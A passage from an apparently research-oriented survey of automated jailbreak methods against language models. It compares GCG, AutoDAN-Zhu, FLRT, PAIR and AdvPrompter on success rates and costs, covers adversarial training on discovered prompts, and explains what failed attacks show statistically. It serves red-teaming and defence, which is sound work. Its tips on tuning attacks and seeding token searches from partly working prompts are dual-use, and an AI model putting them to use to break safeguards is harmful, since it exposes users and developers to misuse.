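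*Claudini* also shows how sensitive these attacks are to their settings. Automatic tuning lowered plain GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the best untuned method's 3.23. A red team that uses default settings may therefore underestimate an attack, and a paper that tunes only its own method may overstate its improvement over others. AutoDAN-Zhu is also sensitive to the weight between its two objectives, since the weight that worked on Vicuna was too weak for Llama 2.

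### Will white-box search become more important?

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) attributes many researchers' shift towards black-box attacks partly to the powerful computers needed to run a white-box model. This is less of an obstacle for a developer, which already has the weights and the hardware.

Thompson and Sklar accept that black-box methods were about as effective as white-box ones in 2024, but doubt that this will last. They expect developers to fix the weaknesses that are easy to find, after which white-box search will be very helpful or even necessary for finding the rest.

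Results on Llama 2 offer some evidence that white-box access helps. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests and BEAST on at most 12%, while FLRT reached 96%. However, the graders and test sets differed, and FLRT used far more compute. AutoDAN-Zhu also had white-box access but did poorly on the same model, so the access helps only if the search uses it well.

Newer results don't yet show black-box methods falling behind. Adaptive Instruction Composition found jailbreaks for nearly all HarmBench requests to Llama 3 70B, and Inpainting succeeded on about half of the requests to ChatGPT-5 without access to its weights. But these are overall success rates, and Thompson and Sklar's prediction is about the weaknesses left after a developer has fixed the common ones. Testing that prediction would require comparing both kinds of attack on the requests where black-box methods fail.

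A developer can combine gradient-based search with prompts written by people or models. Thompson and Sklar suggest starting a token search from a written prompt that already partly works. A few rounds may then be enough to strengthen it. They estimate that a full FLRT attack on a 7B model costs less than $1, which is affordable for the most important requests, though attacking a larger model would cost more.

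Researchers at several companies have developed such attacks. Adobe researchers worked on AutoDAN-Zhu, and Meta researchers built AdvPrompter and tested it on Meta's Llama 2. At the bank Capital One, Zymet and colleagues built their experiments on PyRIT, an existing red-teaming toolkit. These are research projects, so they don't show which attacks the companies run before releasing a product.

### Turning found prompts into training data

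Developers can pair the prompts they find with refusals and train the model on the pairs. This training needs many varied examples, so fast methods are more useful. The timings in *AdvPrompter* imply that AutoDAN-Zhu would need about 760 hours to generate 2,000 suffixes for individual requests, while AdvPrompter would need about 17 hours, including its training.

In the paper's experiment, the researchers generated 2,000 prompts for each of two models and trained each model to refuse them. The table shows success on requests that were not in the generator's training data.

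| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Six attempts, before | Six attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 43.3% | 0.9% | 81.8% | 3.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7% | 0.0% | 93.3% | 1.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, so a developer would also need prompts like the ones An and colleagues generated to test for this.

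The researchers then retrained the generator against the hardened models. The new attack was still about a third as effective as the original had been on the unhardened models. Most of the apparent protection had been specific to the kinds of prompts the original generator produced. Repeating the cycle might protect against more attacks, but the researchers left that for later work.

Thompson and Sklar recommend storing prompts as text, as AutoDAN-Zhu does. They also advise barring the search from using the special tokens that mark the start or end of a message, since a commercial service would filter them out. Without these precautions, an auditor may report a weakness that no user could exploit.

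### What a failed attack can show

A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. A failed one proves much less, even after many attempts. If an attack has a probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack fails in all n independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. After 300 failures and no successes, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds less than about 1% of the time on requests of this kind. A 1% success rate would still be high for a chatbot that receives millions of messages.

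Even this limit applies only to the attack the auditor ran. AutoDAN-Zhu, for example, nearly always failed on Llama 3 8B until researchers gave it a better target opening.
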